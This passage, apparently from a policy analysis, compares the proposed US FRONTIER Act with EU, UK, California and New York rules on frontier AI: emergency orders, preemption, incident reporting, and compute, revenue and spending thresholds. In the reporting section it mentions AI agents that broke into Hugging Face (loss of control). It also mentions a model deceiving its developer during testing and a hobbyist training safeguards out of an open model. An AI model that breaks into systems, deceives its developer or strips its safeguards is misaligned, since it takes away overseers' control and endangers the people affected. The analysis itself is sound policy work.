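The bill would also let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict a model's development, deployment or internal use if it presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". An assessor who finds such a risk must refer it to the Secretary within 72 hours. A provisional order lasts up to 45 days. A final order needs a written finding and lasts up to 90 days, and the Secretary can renew it only with a new finding. The developer can demand a quick hearing where the Secretary must justify the order, and can then go to court. Violating an order could cost $10 million per violation per day.

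If the bill had been law when Fable 5 was suspended, the Commerce Department's secret letter to Anthropic would have had to state the basis for the order and the conditions for lifting it. The department would also have had to find a material risk that the model would contribute, in a single incident, to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to over $1 billion of damage.

Anthropic argued in its defence in June that the flaws were minor and already known, and that other public models could find them. The bill excludes risks from information that is publicly accessible from a source "other than a foundation model". Under that exclusion, Anthropic could cite the fact that flaws were already published, but not the ability of rival models to find them. The drafters presumably wanted to stop developers from excusing their own models by citing what other models can do.

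A provisional order can last 45 days, so it could have covered all 18 days of the Fable controls. The improvement would have been that the order gave reasons and allowed an appeal.

The clause would make emergency orders the only way for a federal official to restrict a frontier model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk. The FDA could still act against a clinical tool that gives dangerous advice, because that is a different ground. It is less clear whether a bank supervisor could tell banks to stop using a model after something like the Mythos announcement. She would have to argue that she was restricting the banks and not the model. Export officials could likewise cite concerns about foreign access. The clause therefore settles the most serious overlap on paper, but an agency could try to get around it by describing its concern in other words.

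### Federal and state powers

The FRONTIER Act distinguishes models from their uses mainly to divide the work between the federal government and the states. As introduced, it would stop states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers concerning outside audits, incident reporting or transparency about catastrophic risk. States would keep their general laws, rules for deployers and users, and protections for minors. Trahan's office wrote that the clause was aimed at laws such as California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315, but the word "new" might lead to a dispute about laws already in force.

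Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that on 19 November 2026 Trahan published a revised summary that turns this into "floor preemption", which would override weaker state laws but leave more protective ones in force. The full text had not appeared ten days later. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that the new version would also expand incident reporting, and would require disclosure and audits when AI systems do most of the work of building their successors. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes, and Trahan was prepared to go ahead without him.

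A federal floor is hard to apply because a state law can be stronger than federal law in one clause and weaker in another. California makes loss of control reportable only if it causes death or injury. The federal bill as introduced is stricter because it has no such condition. California also protects employees who report dangers, a subject that does not appear in the summary of the federal bill. A court would probably have to compare the laws duty by duty, and developers would still have to follow several of them. The technology companies' trade group wants Congress to replace this patchwork.

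### Other proposals and the position in December 2026

On 19 November, the same day Trahan published a plan, Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer released an outline of a SAFE AI Act with safety frameworks, incident reports, outside checks, civil penalties and an emergency power over dangerous models. Jacobs's office, in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), calls it "a floor – not a ceiling" for state law. Beyer said they were still seeking advice on the text. The outline closely resembles Trahan's revised bill, so the main disagreement among these legislators is no longer whether to regulate developers.

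MeriTalk, a trade publication, reports that Senator Maria Cantwell's framework of 7 October would have NIST write standards for AI systems capable of catastrophic harm. Government and independent experts would test models continuously, and outside auditors would confirm that a developer met the standards before it released a covered model. The audit comes closer to approval before release than anything in the summary of the FRONTIER Act. Cantwell also wants human oversight of AI in employment, health care and credit, and a way to challenge decisions, so her framework covers both the model level and the sectoral level.

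None of this was law at the start of December. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists no action on the FRONTIER Act since it was referred to two House committees on the day it was introduced. The bill will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reports that Ted Lieu wants his AI Kill Switch Act passed before then and is also drafting a testing and disclosure bill with a federal floor.

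In the November elections the Democrats won at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. They will still need four Republican senators to overcome a filibuster, and either President Trump's signature or a two-thirds vote in each chamber to override his veto. His administration's policy framework opposes any new federal rulemaking body for AI, and an Under Secretary with power to write rules would almost certainly count as one.

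Congress has a similar problem, because a broad AI bill can fall under many committees. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that the June draft was 269 pages long and would have gone to as many as eight House committees, so its drafters split it into 11 bills. Some Democrats proposed a select panel on AI for the new House, but Lau and colleagues cite a report that incoming committee leaders were lobbying against it to protect their jurisdictions.

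### What developers must report

Reporting duties differ most in what counts as an incident. If the FRONTIER Act had been in force in July 2026, OpenAI would probably have had to report the agents that broke into Hugging Face. The bill lists loss of control as a critical safety incident even if no one is hurt. Its exception for tests designed to provoke bad behaviour covers only a model that deceives its developer. The AI Kill Switch Act's broader exception for testing might have excused the company.

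The recipients would have been the Under Secretary and any state attorney general who had asked for copies. The EU's duty to report serious incidents has no general requirement of physical injury either, but it applies only to models on the EU market.

Reporting deadlines matter less than they seem to, because they all depend on the developer noticing something. California gives a developer 15 days from discovering an incident, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. New York will give 72 hours once the developer has determined that an incident occurred. The EU's code of practice, which developers can sign to show that they comply, sets limits from two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure to 15 days for some other harms. OpenAI learned of the Medicare breach only in August, so even a one-hour deadline would have left the Australian government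 uninformed for weeks. Once OpenAI did know, the government would have heard well before 10 September under a 72-hour rule.

### Computing power as a trigger

In nearly all these laws and bills, the first test of whether a model is covered is the computing power used to train it. A developer knows roughly how much it will use before training starts, so the law can apply before anyone knows what the model can do. If premise 2 is right, a law triggered by particular dangerous abilities would often apply too late.

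Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that this proxy is getting worse. Developers now gain much of a model's ability from later training and from letting it reason longer before it answers, and a fixed statutory number doesn't account for new techniques. They also think many risks come from a company's overall conduct, including how it guards its weights and uses its models internally, and the size of one training run doesn't measure that conduct.

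DeepSeek-V3, which a Chinese company released in December 2024, is a good example of the first problem. Training a language model takes about six operations per active parameter for each token, or piece of a word, in the training text. DeepSeek reported 37 billion active parameters and 14.8 trillion tokens, so the run took about 6 × (3.7 × 10^10) × (1.48 × 10^13) = 3.3 × 10^24 operations. This was about a third of the EU's threshold and about a thirtieth of the American one, yet the model competed with some of the best of its time.

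A fixed threshold also becomes less accurate over time, in two opposite ways. It covers more harmless models as computing power gets cheaper, because ordinary companies doing nothing dangerous will eventually be able to afford a run of 10^26 operations. It also misses more capable models as training methods improve. If the computing power needed to reach a given level of ability halves each year, a model that needs 10^26 operations today will need 1.25 × 10^25 in three years, well below the threshold.

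The FRONTIER Act deals with only one of these. The Under Secretary could raise the thresholds by regulation but not lower them. Yet the bill requires her to account for better algorithms and to set each threshold so that it covers the models and developers that present catastrophic risk. Better algorithms are mostly a reason to lower the thresholds, which she would have to ask Congress to do.

The bill is also ambiguous about downstream developers. It counts the original training run together with any further training that "the developer applies to a preceding foundation model". On one reading, a hobbyist who spends an evening training the safeguards out of an open model trained with 2 × 10^26 operations becomes a frontier developer. The drafters may not have meant this, though it would cover someone whom sectoral regulators miss.

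### Revenue and spending as triggers

*Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Hendrix, 2026) explains that the June draft imposed duties on companies that had trained a frontier model and had at least $500 million in annual revenue. Revenue thresholds protect small companies, but they can miss a company that uses its model only internally, because that model brings in no sales. This may be why the July bill sharply cut the revenue figure and added spending as a criterion.

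Ball and Ramakrishnan would replace the training threshold with one based on spending, covering any company that spends, for example, more than $1 billion a year on advanced AI research and development. This rule would exempt start-ups and would not have to be updated whenever training methods changed. It would also cover a company between training runs, when its older models and its security may still need monitoring. The FRONTIER Act's spending threshold for large developers is $1 billion over three years, about a third as much per year.

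Four invented companies show how the triggers differ.

| Company | EU duties for systemic risk | California's heavier duties | FRONTIER Act's large tier | Spending above $1 billion a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sells a model trained with 3 × 10^26 operations, earns $20 billion a year and spends $6 billion on AI | Yes | Yes | Yes, and the very large tier | Yes |
| Keeps a model of 2 × 10^26 operations for its own research, sells nothing and spends $2 billion a year | Not before it offers the model in the EU | No | No | Yes |
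| Sells a very capable model of 4 × 10^24 operations, earns $60 million a year and spends $100 million | Only if the Commission designates the model | No | No | No |
| Spends $2 billion a year on self-driving cars and trains no general-purpose model | No | No | No | Depends on what counts as advanced AI research |

The research company is the best case for a spending trigger, because it exactly fits the worry about internal deployment. The FRONTIER Act would class it as an ordinary frontier developer. It would have to report a loss of control, and the Secretary could stop its work in an emergency, but it would not have to write a risk framework or let in an auditor.

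The main objection to the spending trigger is that it would miss a company that finds a cheap way to build a dangerous model. The company would stay exempt until it grew, and by then others may have copied the model's weights. Of the regimes in the table, only the EU's could cover such a company, because the Commission can designate a model on grounds other than computing power. A defender of the trigger can reply that if $100 million is enough to build such a model, hundreds of companies and many governments could do it, and supervising a handful of developers would no longer contain the danger under any trigger. That is probably true, but the first such company might still be worth supervising for the months before the others catch up.

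A legislature could combine the triggers. The FRONTIER Act joins them with "and", so a company that falls below any one of the thresholds avoids the heavier duties. Joining them with "or" would cover the research company, but also some firms that pose no frontier risk, such as the car company.

Representative Pramila Jayapal's proposed charter system instead uses a company's valuation. An AI company valued at $1 billion or more would need Congress's approval to operate, and one valued at less would need a charter from a new authority, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026). But the framework does not define "AI company", and a company's valuation can change when the capabilities of its models have not.

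### The regimes compared

| Regime | Trigger | Main duties on developers | Responsible body | What stays with sectoral regulators | How overlaps are settled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | Each existing regulator's own trigger | None specific to frontier models | Existing regulators, with the AI Security Institute testing by agreement | Everything | Voluntary coordination |
| EU AI Act | Offering a general-purpose model in the EU, with heavier duties presumed above 10^25 operations | Documentation for all, and risk assessment, safeguards, security and incident reports for the most capable | European Commission, through the AI Office | Most uses, including medical devices and banking | The AI Office obtains information for national authorities, and supervises many products built on their maker's own model |
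| California SB 53 | 10^26 operations, with heavier duties above $500 million in yearly revenue | Published risk framework, model reports, incident reports | Office of Emergency Services for reports, attorney general for enforcement | Their existing powers | No special procedure between state agencies |
| New York RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Large developers of frontier models | Published safety plans, incident reports within 72 hours | New office in the Department of Financial Services, attorney general for enforcement | Their existing powers, including the same department's supervision of banks | The new office has its own statute, separate from banking law |
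| FRONTIER Act, as introduced | 10^26 operations, with higher tiers for revenue and spending over 36 months | Model and incident reports for all, then frameworks and audits, then licensed assessors | Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, with emergency orders from the Secretary | Federal agencies' ordinary powers over uses, and state rules for deployers and users | Emergency orders are the only federal route for imminent catastrophic risk, and state duties on developers give way (only the weaker ones, in Trahan's revision) |
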